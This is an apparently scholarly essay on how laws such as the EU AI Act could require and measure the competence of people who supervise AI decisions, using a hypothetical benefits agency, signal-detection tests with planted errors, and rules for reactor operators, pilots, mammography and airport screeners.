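Since the Supreme Court's *Cavendish* judgment of 2015, English courts have refused to enforce an agreed sum payable on breach only if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer asks whether maintaining human fallback capability could be such an interest. In his model the answer is circular, because courts recognise the interest only if pledges sustain a market for real skill, and pledges can do so only if courts enforce them above the actual loss. His calibration for England has a tipping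 point at 1.77 times the loss. If the parties expect courts to enforce less than that, their expectations fall to compensation for the actual loss and no pledge works.

These results come from a formal model. Bauer chose its figures to fit legal sources and an earlier paper of his, and did not estimate them from contract data. He knows of no court that has recognised the interest he models. The analysis explains why a promise to maintain skill may be worth little in court, but it is not evidence of how judges will rule.

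The parties can avoid much of the problem through drafting, as Bauer accepts. The English rule on penalties concerns sums due for breaking a contract, not payments for performing it, so the agency could pay an extra fee for each reviewer who passes a quarterly exercise. But benefit claimants are not parties to the contract, and most could not enforce it.

### One wrongful refusal, three proceedings

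Suppose the agency's system has been in service since January 2028. The rules on lodgers' rent change in January 2030, and the vendor updates the software five months late. In that time the system wrongly recommends refusing 400 claims. Caseworkers catch 128 of these errors and approve the other 272 refusals. One of the 272 claimants falls behind with her rent and loses her flat.

She complains to the market surveillance authority, as Article 85 allows anyone to do. In Germany she could turn to the Federal Network Agency, which Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) describes as the central authority for supervision and complaints. The agency she complained about produces course certificates from 2028 but no evidence of any check since. It also produces an unanswered email from March 2030 in which a team leader warned that three caseworkers could no longer calculate rental income.

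The authority gives the agency 15 working days to have every refusal reviewed by someone who can work out an entitlement. That is too little time to rebuild the skill, so the agency moves staff from its appeals unit and suspends automated recommendations for claimants with lodgers. If the agency challenges the order, it will probably lose, because the order preserves its freedom under Article 26(3) to choose the method.

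A fine is less certain. For the period after March, the authority can argue that the agency knowingly left three people in a role for which they lacked the competence, which is close to the wording of Article 26(2). For the two years before the email, it can argue only that the agency should have checked. Unless guidelines or a judgment had by then established a duty to check, the agency has a good defence that it could not have foreseen one. The member state may also have exempted public bodies from fines, as Article 99(8) allows and as Germany did for GDPR fines. A private contractor doing the same work would not have this protection.

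The claimant's appeal against the refusal is simpler than either proceeding. She only has to show that the decision was wrong to recover the unpaid benefit, whatever the caseworker knew. To recover the cost of losing her home, she must sue, and the agency will reply that a competent caseworker might have missed the error too. If caseworkers caught 80 percent of errors in the first year, competent ones would have missed 80 of the 400 errors instead of 272. The chance that a competent caseworker would have prevented any one of the 272 refusals is therefore 192 in 272, or about 71 percent. That would be enough for a court that decides on the balance of probabilities, as Irish courts do, but other courts may require greater certainty. She could not make this calculation without a first-year figure.

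The agency may also ask why she did not appeal sooner. Under German law on official liability, she would lose her claim to damages if she had carelessly failed to use a legal remedy that could have prevented the harm. If she wins, the agency can try to recover the money from the vendor because its update was late. The vendor will answer that the contract required a caseworker who could recognise a wrong refusal.

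## How can a supervisor's competence be measured?

The claimant who lost her flat could estimate her chances in court only because the agency knew its caseworkers had caught 80 percent of the system's errors in the first year. An agency can measure this by planting errors. It takes old claims whose correct outcome it knows, attaches a wrong recommendation to some of them, and counts how many of the wrong recommendations a caseworker rejects. This count is not enough by itself, because a caseworker who rejected every recommendation would catch every planted error but be useless as a supervisor.

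### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

The test therefore also has to include correct recommendations. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) defines two rates for airport security officers. The hit rate, H, is the share of bags containing a prohibited item that an officer identifies. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless bags that she suspects. For a caseworker, H is the share of wrong recommendations she rejects, and F is the share of correct ones she rejects.

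Signal detection theory combines the two rates into one measure of ability. It assumes that every recommendation arouses some degree of suspicion and that the caseworker rejects it if her suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong recommendations arouse more suspicion on average, but the two ranges overlap, so she makes both kinds of mistake. Her sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

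d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a share into the point on the bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. The point is measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.10) is about −1.28.

Suppose a caseworker rejects 80 percent of wrong recommendations and 10 percent of correct ones in the first year. Her d′ is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.12. Two years later she still rejects 10 percent of the correct ones but only 60 percent of the wrong ones, so her d′ has fallen to 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.53. A d′ of zero would mean she rejected wrong and correct recommendations equally often, as she would if she were guessing.

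If her false-alarm rate had fallen to about 3 percent over the same two years, her d′ would still be 2.12. On this measure she would be as able as before but more reluctant to override. This reluctance is plausible when the AI is rarely wrong. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that security officers detect fewer threats when threats are rare, because they become less inclined to report one. A reluctant caseworker may need only regular reminders that errors occur, while one who has lost the skill needs practice. Claimants are no better off if the cause is reluctance, since 40 percent of the errors still get past her.

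The formula assumes that suspicion varies equally widely for wrong and correct recommendations. Sterchi and colleagues found that this assumption fails for baggage. When they told 31 officers to be quicker to suspect a bag, d′ fell, although the officers' ability should not have changed. An alternative measure stayed constant:

dₐ = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Here s is the spread for harmless bags divided by the spread for dangerous ones. If s is 1, the formula gives d′. In a second experiment with 124 officers, s was about 0.5, possibly because some prohibited items are much harder to see than others. Some errors in benefit decisions are also harder to spot than others. A misapplied income rule, for example, is harder to spot than a missing signature. With s at 0.5, the caseworker's dₐ falls from 1.88 to 1.13 if her false-alarm rate stays at 10 percent. If that rate drops to 3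 percent, dₐ still falls to about 1.50, so she has lost some ability. An agency that reported only d′ could miss this loss, and Sterchi and colleagues recommend calculating both measures.

### How many planted errors does a test need?

A caseworker who catches 12 of 20 planted errors scores 60 percent, but with so few errors in the test, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 80 percent.

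An agency needs about 80 planted errors in each round of testing to reliably detect a fall from 80 to 60 percent in the share caught. "Reliably" here means that it would notice a real fall four times in five and, when nothing had changed, wrongly report a change one time in twenty. With 20 errors per round, it would notice the same fall only about one time in four. Detecting a fall from 80 to 70 percent would take nearly 300 errors per round.

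If one recommendation in ten is wrong, as in the agency's first year, a test with 80 planted errors needs 800 claims. At 15 minutes each, that would take one caseworker 200 hours. Making half the recommendations wrong would cut the test to 160 claims, but if half the files contain errors, the caseworker will soon start checking more carefully than she does at work.

A short test can still detect a large drop in a caseworker's ability to catch errors. With a pass mark of 13 out of 20, it would fail about 3 percent of caseworkers who still catch 80 percent of errors and almost everyone who catches only 30 percent, but it would pass about 42 percent of those who have slipped to 60 percent. The agency could also pool results from twelve caseworkers with seven planted errors each, and the 84 errors would be roughly enough to show whether the team has declined. That would answer the vendor's question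 about whether people can oversee its system, but it would not show which caseworkers lack the competence that Article 26(2) requires of each person the agency assigns.

Airports test their X-ray officers during ordinary work. The machines add stored images of guns, knives and bombs to the scans of some real bags, so each officer's results accumulate over months. At many airports, an officer whose hit rate falls below a minimum has to retrain and pass a test before returning to work. An agency that planted two wrong recommendations a week in each caseworker's queue would have 80 test cases for each caseworker after forty weeks. Because she would not know which files were tests, the results would reflect how she ordinarily works, while an announced exercise shows what she can do when she is trying.

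This works only if the planted cases look real. When Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 officers to rate 600 such images from one airport, about a third looked unrealistic, for example because a gun lay where no attacker would hide it. An officer may learn to recognise the fakes instead of the weapons. A supervisor could likewise spot invented claimants who lack a normal record of past payments. The agency would also have to intercept every planted refusal before a letter went out.

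The planted errors also have to be equally difficult from one round to the next. In a test described in *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44 percent of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10 percent of the correct ratings, a d′ of about 1.13. They caught 29 percent of errors of two points on the rating scale and 55 percent of errors of four points, so an agency could improve its caseworkers' scores simply by planting bigger errors. The experts revised their own ratings only slightly more often when the AI was wrong (21 percent of the time) than when it was right (17 percent). Many had evidently noticed a problem and done nothing about it, so the agency should count the refusals that caseworkers reverse, not the ones they say they doubt.

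### Testing with and without the AI

With the AI switched on, a planted-error test shows how a caseworker performs in her normal job, with a recommendation already on the screen. In a test without it, she works out the entitlement from the file, which shows whether she still knows the rules. The agency needs both results to choose a remedy:

| Without the AI | With the AI | Likely explanation | Possible remedy |
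|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Poor | She defers to the system or has too little time | More time, or a screen that asks for her decision first |
| Poor | Good | A warning tool finds the errors for her, or the planted errors are easy | Practice before the tool fails |
| Poor | Poor | She has lost the skill or never had it | Training, or a different supervisor |
| Good | Good | She is competent for the kinds of error tested | A later retest |

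In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamp eligibility to 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food stamps. A control group of 31 answered alone. The other 94 saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot, which was right between 53 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the participant.

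Caseworkers in the control group, who had no chatbot, answered 49 percent of questions correctly, while those with the most accurate chatbots answered 76 percent correctly. An agency that tested its staff only with a good AI would see the higher figure and could not tell how little they knew without it. Wrong suggestions did the most damage on the easy questions, cutting accuracy by two thirds. Caseworkers could usually answer these questions alone, so missing knowledge does not explain the failure.

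Caseworkers also rejected good advice. On the hardest questions they got 65 percent right even when every suggestion was correct, so an agency has to measure how often supervisors reject correct suggestions as well as how often they accept wrong ones. The experiment compared groups rather than testing each person under both conditions, so it cannot identify which individuals deferred too much. The participants were also advisers who cover many programmes. When working without AI, officials who decide benefits claims would probably score higher than these advisers.

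Gosciak and colleagues' method for writing questions would suit the agency. They took topics from official records of real mistakes in food stamp cases and had two experts confirm each answer. The agency could take its topics from successful appeals. But planted errors test only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant, so a test written before the lodger rules changed would not show whether caseworkers understand the new ones.

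### What happens to human skill when the checking tool improves?

Gan and Gan use the same measure, d′, to model an organisation in which skilled people and an automated checker both look for a particular kind of error. For the agency, the checker could be an extra tool that scores how likely each recommendation is to be wrong. If the people and the tool provide independent evidence, the squares of their sensitivities add up to the square of their combined sensitivity. A caseworker with an unaided d′ of 1.5 and a tool with a d′ of 2.0 should together reach 2.5, because 2.25 + 4 = 6.25. If she scores only 2.0 with the tool, she is adding nothing to it, perhaps because she just follows it. A tool that shows a simple warning instead of a graded score may also cause part of a shortfall.

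In each period, the organisation decides how much practice and training to pay for, knowing that 15 percent of its staff's skill will otherwise fade. It minimises the combined cost of this upkeep and of the errors it misses. When the checker is good, extra human skill prevents few additional errors, so the organisation buys less of it. Gan and Gan solve the model for three checkers, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent:

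| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it first fails | Ten periods after it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These results come from a model with invented parameters, and nobody has observed them in a workplace. The organisation in the model is not careless and cannot pass its losses to others, so its weak performance after a failure comes from a reasonable decision about costs. An organisation that bears only 30 percent of the harm invests even less, and its detection rate when the intermediate checker first fails is 23 percent instead of 50 percent. The benefits agency may resemble that organisation, since a wrongly refused claimant bears most of the harm.

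The better checker still lets fewer errors through on average. Over a long simulated history, 8.8 percent of errors get past the organisation with the best checker, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the weakest. During interruptions, however, the organisation with the best checker does worse, missing 41.3 percent of errors compared with 23.0 percent. The model therefore gives no reason to refuse good tools, but it shows that a high detection rate while the tool works is poor evidence of what people can do alone. The main result also depends on the tool being a substitute for skill. In some jobs a better tool makes expertise more valuable, which would give the organisation a reason to keep more of it.

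The model covers failures that people notice, but the vendor's late update on lodgers' rent is a silent failure, since the system keeps producing recommendations and nobody knows they are wrong. Gan and Gan propose scoring the tool by itself on new cases from current work, so that a drop in its d′ reveals the problem. Once the organisation knows, it can also accept more false alarms. In the model, raising the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent lifts initial detection with the most informative checker from 21.5 to 50.6 percent. For the agency, that would mean sending many more claims for a second look.

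### Turning a reserve into a test score

Gan and Gan's reserve was 1 ÷ 0.9³, or 1.372, times the capability the organisation needs, given a 10 percent loss per period and a four-period delay before training takes effect.

The agency could use that margin to set a target for its tests. Suppose it wants caseworkers to catch at least 80 percent of errors without the AI, with 10 percent false alarms, until retraining takes effect. That requires a d′ of 2.12, whose square is 4.51. Gan and Gan count only skill above that of an untrained person, whose squared d′ they assume to be 0.25 in their illustration, which leaves 4.26. Multiplying by 1.372 gives 5.84, and adding back the 0.25 gives 6.09, which is a d′ of about 2.47. At the same false-alarm rate, this means a caseworker has to catch about 88 percent of errors today for the agency to be reasonably sure she will still catch 80 percent when retraining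 takes effect.

The agency does not know its real rate of loss, so 88 percent is only an example. Measuring the rate would take repeated tests over several years, and a single round with 20 planted errors could not distinguish 88 percent from 80 percent.

Gan and Gan propose an experiment that would supply such figures. Several teams that do the same recurring task would receive a checking tool in random order, so that some had used it for longer than others. Researchers would measure everyone's skill beforehand and record how much practice and training each team had afterwards. From time to time they would take the tool away and test people on planted errors. They would also give some randomly chosen teams extra training, to see whether this prevents a decline in skill.

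If unaided scores held steady while practice fell, skill in that task would be fading more slowly than in the model. The experiment would need many cases, because with 100 wrong and 100 correct ones the standard error of d′² is about 0.8, while skill in the model's intermediate organisation fades by only 0.37 per period without upkeep. To detect that loss, researchers would have to combine results from several teams or wait several periods. A ministry that introduces its system office by office could randomise the order at little extra cost, but only before the first office starts.

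### Checklists and experiments

An inspector could also examine the agency's arrangements instead of testing caseworkers. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, place the options on a scale from a checklist to an experiment. A checklist would turn Article 14 into items such as whether the supervisor has been told about automation bias and adequately trained, and whether the system has a stop button.

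Such a list is cheap, and auditors already know how to use one. But an agency can tick every item while its caseworkers approve wrong refusals. No list can be complete, since more items could always be added, such as the skills a supervisor needs or the maximum length of a shift. Langer and colleagues add that it is unclear how often an auditor should repeat the check.

In an experiment, supervisors would monitor the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they detected faulty outputs and correctly overrode them. This comes closer to the purpose of the law than checking which courses supervisors have completed. EDPS (2025), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, calls oversight of automated decisions effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, which course records don't show.

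Experiments are expensive and need people trained in psychology or similar fields. Their results may not apply in other workplaces, and an agency might have to repeat the experiments after a software update or a change of staff. Some questions also have no agreed right answer. Fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once, and in a benefits office two experienced officials may disagree about whether a family's hardship is "exceptional". A test of competence works best for rules with a definite answer, such as how to count a lodger's rent.

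Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, because an organisation can always justify its choice afterwards. They suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. That trigger would fail at the benefits agency. Its checklist would be clear because every caseworker would have a certificate, and the experiment would never take place. A better trigger would be a fact about the work, such as caseworkers no longer deciding any claims unaided.

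### Conditions outside the individual

A caseworker can pass every test and still be unable to supervise the system in practice. *Keeping an Eye on AI* treats the monitoring of AI as signal detection, and the same framework lists five preconditions for effective oversight:

- the relevant information is available to the supervisor;
- she can detect it;
- she interprets it correctly;
- she has the capability to act, which includes authority and willingness as well as skill;
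- an intervention is feasible in the circumstances.

A planted-error test measures detection, interpretation and the skill part of the fourth condition, but little of the rest. The test file contains the tenancy agreement that shows a lodger, but in real work another department may hold it. The test allows 15 minutes per claim, but the daily workload may allow only one minute. A caseworker may reverse a refusal in a test but let it stand at work because her manager rewards speed. Two people who share the supervision may each rely on the other, a risk revealed by the hiring-system example in the framework's template.

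Willingness also depends on what the job is like. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 student answers. Many tried to check each one and found this ineffective and frustrating. People who find the work frustrating may do well in a short test but badly after a year on the job.

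The agency also decides which claims a caseworker sees. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. If the system sends caseworkers only the claims it scores with low confidence, they never see a wrong refusal scored with high confidence, and even a perfect score on the planted-error test would not help the person refused.

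The framework also distinguishes the caseworker's real-time checks from systemic oversight, in which someone watches for patterns across many cases. A caseworker who sees one claimant with a lodger refused each month may reasonably think each case is borderline. An analyst who sees 400 such refusals could suspect an outdated rule, even without knowing how to calculate an entitlement. Individual scores therefore cannot show whether the organisation would notice the problem.

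The agency's tests should also depend on what it expects of its supervisors. The framework describes three increasingly demanding forms of effectiveness. In the first, people can take over when the system fails, so a caseworker must be able to decide claims unaided. In the second, they can find the system's errors, so she must be able to reject wrong recommendations. In the third, people and the system together do better than either alone, so the agency would also have to know how accurate the AI is without her. In the Los Angeles experiment, caseworkers with the most accurate chatbots were less accurate overall than if they had accepted every suggestion, though they might still have caught a serious error by the chatbot.

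### Cheaper substitutes for a test

Most organisations will already have records that seem relevant to competence. Training hours are the easiest to count, but they don't measure what anyone learned. The number of hours required is also arbitrary. FindATrial's *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis* describes a trial that accepts doctors with at least 10 hours of instruction, while the physicians in Sánchez's review had completed 20 hours and still followed wrong advice. A certificate is better evidence if its holder had to pass an examination, but it shows only what the holder could do on that day. Years of experience are also weak evidence. The Los Angeles caseworkers had about four years on average and, unaided, got half the questions wrong.

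Override rates are hard to interpret because the same rate can come from a better AI or from weaker supervision, as the agency's log showed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. This comparison reveals when a reviewer never overrides a system that is sometimes wrong, but it does not show whether a reviewer with a plausible rate rejects the right recommendations.

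| Measure | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training hours | Attendance | No evidence of learning or memory |
| Certificate | Ability on the day of the examination | Becomes outdated, and may cover the software but not benefits law |
| Override rate | How often caseworkers disagree with the AI | Fits both good and bad supervision |
| Time per case | Whether a proper review was possible | Enough time does not prove that a review took place |
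| Planted errors caught with the AI | Performance in ordinary conditions | Can conceal weak unaided skill |
| Planted errors caught without the AI | Knowledge of the underlying work | Does not show whether the caseworker would contradict the AI |
| Approved claims that experts decide again | Errors that reach claimants | Does not show why caseworkers missed them |

Review times and override rates are better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. If a file takes ten minutes to read and the median review lasts forty seconds, most caseworkers are not reading the files, even if they are certified. If the median is twelve minutes, they may be reading carefully or doing something else. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* similarly compares review time with the time a competent reviewer needs, and measures competence by the rate at which reviewers catch planted faults unaided. An agency with a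 limited budget could monitor review times and overrides continuously and reserve the long tests for teams whose figures look unusual. It would also have to test some teams at random, because a caseworker who reads every file slowly but no longer knows the rules would look normal on both measures.

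## Should the law set explicit measures of competence?

An agency allowed to choose its own evidence of competence will probably choose certificates and training hours, because it already has them. Legislators who want better evidence have to specify it in the law. They have done so for reactor operators, airline pilots, airport screeners and doctors who read mammograms. In all of these jobs, lost skill can go unnoticed until someone is hurt.

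### Reactor operators

A US reactor operator must do the job regularly to keep an active licence. *Conditions of licenses*, in the US government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), sets the minimum at seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter. Before an operator who falls short can resume her licensed duties, the plant must certify that her qualifications are current and that she has worked at least 40 hours under a qualified operator in the position she will fill. Those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and all required shift handovers.

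Most shifts are uneventful, so a shift count shows little more than attendance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the operators, therefore also requires them to pass tests. Under the requalification rules in the eCFR, each operator must pass an operating test every year and a comprehensive written examination as part of a training programme that lasts at most two years. Operators must also practise a list of events, on a simulator if necessary. They practise twelve of these every year, including a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power, and others every two years, including the malfunction of an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction. An operator who fails may need more training before the NRC lets her return to duty.

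In 2026 the NRC published rules for new kinds of reactor that leave out the shift count. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes them as an optional and less prescriptive route to a licence. Under eCFR's *Training, examination, and proficiency program*, the plant writes its own programme to ensure that operators work in the role "as needed to maintain proficiency", and sets out how they will regain it after a lapse. The NRC approves this programme when it licenses the plant.

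Operators must still take an examination at least once every 24 months. The plant proposes the method and pass criteria, again for the NRC's approval. Anyone who fails or misses the examination is taken off duty until they complete any necessary retraining and pass a retake. The NRC is more lenient with reactors that can handle an accident without operators' help. For these, eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* also lets the plant propose the interval between examinations.

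### Pilots, and a regulator that did not count

The American rule on recent flying experience, eCFR's *Pilot qualification*, requires pilots to make at least three take-offs and landings every 90 days, which they may do in an approved simulator. A pilot who lapses has to do three more under a check pilot, an examiner who can certify other pilots. At least one of these take-offs must include a simulated failure of the most critical engine, and the check pilot can ask for further manoeuvres. The rule requires more of pilots who have practised less. But it covers only take-offs and landings, and it does not specify how much of either the pilot must fly by hand.

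In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) addressed the rest of the flight, after its analysts had seen an increase in manual handling errors. FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a one-page safety notice with a two-paragraph discussion, encouraged airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand. It set no minimum and did not call for record-keeping.

Three years later, auditors from the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General visited nine airlines for *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). Only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two airlines discouraged manual flying in normal conditions, and one of them restricted it to "low-threat" environments, where its managers said its pilots rarely flew. FAA officials estimated that automation did 90 percent of the flying but had no industry-wide data to check this. The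 FAA had asked for manual flying practice but had not asked anyone to measure it, so it could not tell whether airlines had followed its advice.

The auditors also wanted the FAA to define metrics for pilot monitoring, which means watching the flight path, the automation and the other pilot for errors. Monitoring is close to what a supervisor of AI does. FAA inspectors had told the auditors that they did not know how to assess monitoring beyond listening for pilots' call-outs to each other. Industry experts suggested measuring whether pilots notice changes to the autopilot's settings or deviations from the flight path, which would amount to a planted-error test. The FAA agreed to define the duties involved but rejected "metrics as the basis for training".

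The FAA has since issued *Flightpath Management* (2022), which offers airlines more guidance and recommended practices on the same subject. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, has reported that some airlines require full automation at all times except take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible. This shows that a regulator that only encourages practice may learn very little about it. The evidence does not show that flying has become more dangerous, and the auditors themselves say automation has contributed to America's impressive safety record.

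### Mammograms and baggage

American doctors who interpret mammograms must also meet a legal minimum of recent hands-on work. According to the eCFR, they must normally read 240 examinations under supervision within six months to qualify, and at least 960 in every 24 months to stay qualified.

A second requirement is that each clinic have a system for recording what happened to its patients, and inspectors check for one, according to the National Academies' *Improving Breast Imaging Quality Standards* (2005). The clinic follows up positive mammograms and compares them with the pathology findings. Since 2024 it has also had to calculate each doctor's cancer detection rate and the share of patients the doctor recalls for further tests, but the law sets no minimum for either rate.

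This audit is attractive because a biopsy can show whether the doctor was right, so nobody has to rely on a second reader. But screening finds roughly five cancers in every 1,000 examinations, so a doctor who reads only the minimum will see about five in two years, which is far too few to distinguish a good reader from a mediocre one.

EU aviation security rules define competency as the ability to demonstrate suitable knowledge and skills, and they require X-ray screeners to take regular image recognition tests. Because real weapons are rare, airports can test screeners with weapon images that their machines insert into ordinary scans, a technique called threat image projection. *Science & Security* (2018), the newsletter of the Swiss research centre CASRA, adds that the technique helps to keep screeners attentive. It also warns that analysing the results by hand is slow and prone to error,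 although the centre developed software for this analysis and so has a commercial interest in the claim. The method still needs work after many years of use. In October 2025, a task force of European aviation authorities endorsed two new guidance documents on it, according to ECAC's *Review of key security initiatives* (2025).

### Four kinds of rule

These fields use four kinds of rule between them, and a legislator could adapt any of them for the benefits agency:

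| Kind of rule | Existing example | Possible version for the agency | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice floor | Seven shifts a quarter, three landings in 90 days, 960 mammograms in two years | Each caseworker decides ten claims a month without the system | Whether she decides them correctly |
| Periodic test | Annual operating test for reactor operators | Each caseworker faces 20 planted errors a year, mixed with correct recommendations | Kinds of error that nobody planted |
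| Outcome audit | Comparison of mammograms with pathology results | Experts decide 300 approved claims again each year | Which caseworkers have lost the skill |
| Duty to set one's own measure | Proficiency programmes for new reactors | The agency chooses a test, an interval and a pass mark, and justifies them in writing | Weak measures that the agency chose because they are easy to meet |

A minimum practice requirement for supervisors has to count work done without the AI, so copying the numbers from the older rules would be a mistake. A caseworker could work the required number of shifts by approving recommendations all day, without deciding a single claim. The older rules may develop the same problem. The mammography rule counts examinations that a doctor has "interpreted or multi-read", which does not distinguish between a mammogram she read alone and one on which software had already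 marked the suspicious areas.

Regulators rarely rely on one kind of rule. The NRC combines a minimum amount of practice with tests, and the mammography rules combine a minimum with an audit. Gan and Gan suggest that organisations adopt three elements of the reactor rules: a minimum volume of unaided checking, a periodic unaided test, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the share of errors the organisation needs to catch, not on hours. Similarly, the FAA's *Advanced Qualification Program* (2017) lets airlines replace a fixed number of training hours with training and evaluation based on proficiency.

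### Why write a measure into the law?

The strongest reason to set explicit measures is certainty. An express rule would end the dispute over whether the agency could have foreseen a fine for failing to check its caseworkers. It would also help a careful agency, which currently cannot tell whether an annual test of 20 errors is more than enough or too little. Even the EU's rule for algorithmic traders, which requires regular evaluation of their skills, leaves firms to guess what evaluation is sufficient.

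An explicit measure also makes a breach easier to prove. Nuclear plants must keep copies of each operator's examinations and answers until her licence comes up for renewal, so an inspector can read what she got wrong, whereas the agency's inspector would find course certificates. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* is right that procedure is a poor proxy for a supervisor's ability, but some procedures are much better proxies than others, and a marked test taken without the AI is one of the better ones.

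Asking supervisors about their own practice would not be enough to establish their competence. The DOT Office of Inspector General cites a 2010 study of 30 experienced US airline pilots, 80 percent of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. When the pilots flew using only basic instruments, their average scores ranged from 2.4 to 3.2, depending on the manoeuvre, on a scale where the FAA's standard was 4.

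The third reason is economic. A legal minimum would counter the incentive to let human skill run down as automated checkers improve, and Gan and Gan's model puts a price on such a minimum. Suppose the law requires every organisation to be able to catch at least half of all errors whenever its checker fails:

| Checker | Cost per period without the minimum | Extra cost of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
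| Least informative | 1.835 | 0 |
| Intermediate | 1.203 | 0 |
| Most informative | 0.701 | 0.106 |

The cost includes the upkeep of skill and the harm from missed errors. Organisations with the two weaker checkers already keep enough skill, so the minimum does not raise their costs. It raises the cost for the organisation with the best checker by about 15 percent, to 0.807, which is still a third less than for the organisation with the intermediate checker. On these figures, the law could require a human reserve without making good AI a poor investment. However, the figures depend on invented parameters, and the cost to a real agency might be much higher.

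The minimum also does not require anyone to estimate how often the checker will fail, which few organisations have enough history to do. It imposes the greatest burden where the law is most needed. With the best checker, an organisation that bears only 30 percent of the harm from its errors would see its own costs rise by 0.190, nearly twice the increase for one that bears all of it. Benefits agencies are therefore likely to resist, because their mistakes fall mainly on claimants.

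### Will supervisors just learn the test?

If the law sets explicit measures of competence, people will, to some extent, perform for the test. One pilot who conducted evaluations for the FAA told the DOT Office of Inspector General that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" when someone is grading them, since that reduces the chance of a mistake. The auditors also cite a 2013 NASA study that presented pilots with abnormal events, some in the predictable form common in airline training and some in a less predictable form. The researchers concluded that what pilots practise in training may not carry over well to real flights. Similarly, a caseworker who knows that every October's test includes three cases with lodgers will learn to handle those cases for the test, but may not be as good at other cases or at other times of year.

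Planting errors at random in ordinary work and rotating their types removes much of this problem. Reactor rules also prohibit any activity that would compromise the fairness or consistency of an examination, regardless of intent, so a training department that leaked questions to help its trainees would still break the law.

Some teaching to the test is also welcome. An expert group on flight monitoring wanted clear standards because it believed that pilots concentrate on the skills they will be evaluated on. Caseworkers probably concentrate on speed now, since that is what their managers can see. If the test requires them to work out an entitlement from the file, preparing for it will give them practice they have been missing.

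### The cost for small deployers

A recruitment firm might have two people supervising a system that ranks job applicants, which is also a high-risk use. A yearly test with 20 planted errors and 20 correct results would take each of them about ten hours at 15 minutes a case, which is tolerable. Preparing 40 cases with reliable answers is harder, and it takes as long for two supervisors as for two hundred. The firm may have nobody who could prepare them except the two people it wants to test.

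Supervisors' competence is harder to test when they oversee AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues point out that thorough testing of systems that act in many steps is too expensive for most deployers. They are writing about tests of the AI, but a test of its supervisor would also need realistic sequences of actions with errors hidden in them.

Shared test sets would reduce the burden. A ministry could write one for all its benefits offices, and a vendor could supply one with its product, much as airports use libraries of stored threat images. A vendor has a reason to choose errors that supervisors will catch, so an authority or a trade association would have to review the selection.

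The law can also require less of small operations. The NRC requires operators of research and other non-power reactors to work only four hours a quarter, compared with at least 56 at a power plant. After a lapse, they need six supervised hours instead of 40. A similar reduction for the recruitment firm might mean a test every two years. Exempting small firms altogether would be harder to defend, because an applicant whom the system wrongly rejects loses just as much when the firm is small.

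### One rule for borders, exams and power grids?

High-risk AI systems do very different jobs, such as assessing asylum applications, marking exams and helping to run electricity networks. Requiring three landings in 90 days makes sense for pilots because every flight ends with a landing. Border guards and examiners share no comparable unit of work, and a general law that invented one would set a meaningless requirement in most of the sectors it covered.

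This is a good argument against a single number but a weak one against explicit measures. The NRC faced the same difficulty on a smaller scale when it wrote rules for reactors that do not yet exist. It dropped the uniform shift count, kept the examination and made each plant define its own programme. An AI law could likewise require each deployer to state which errors its supervisors must be able to catch, how and how often it tests them, and what happens to someone who fails.

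The parallel does not extend to enforcement. The NRC approves each plant's programme in advance, and its staff can attend the examinations. Nobody approves a deployer's arrangements under the AI Act, and the authorities could not review every recruitment firm's test before the firm starts using a system. A duty to set one's own measure would therefore tempt deployers to set an easy one. Requiring publication might help. If benefits agencies had to publish their pass marks and the share of planted errors their caseworkers caught, an agency with a pass mark of 30 percent would face pressure to explain it. To protect caseworkers' privacy, the agencies should publish results for teams, not individuals.

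### What should the pass mark be?

Researchers have not established how good supervision has to be, so a legislator who picked 80 percent would be guessing. But regulators have set minimums without a proven threshold. The reactor rule accepts either seven 8-hour shifts (56 hours) or five 12-hour shifts (60 hours), which suggests that neither total marks the exact point below which skill is lost. A legal minimum can be useful because everyone can see whether an organisation has met it.

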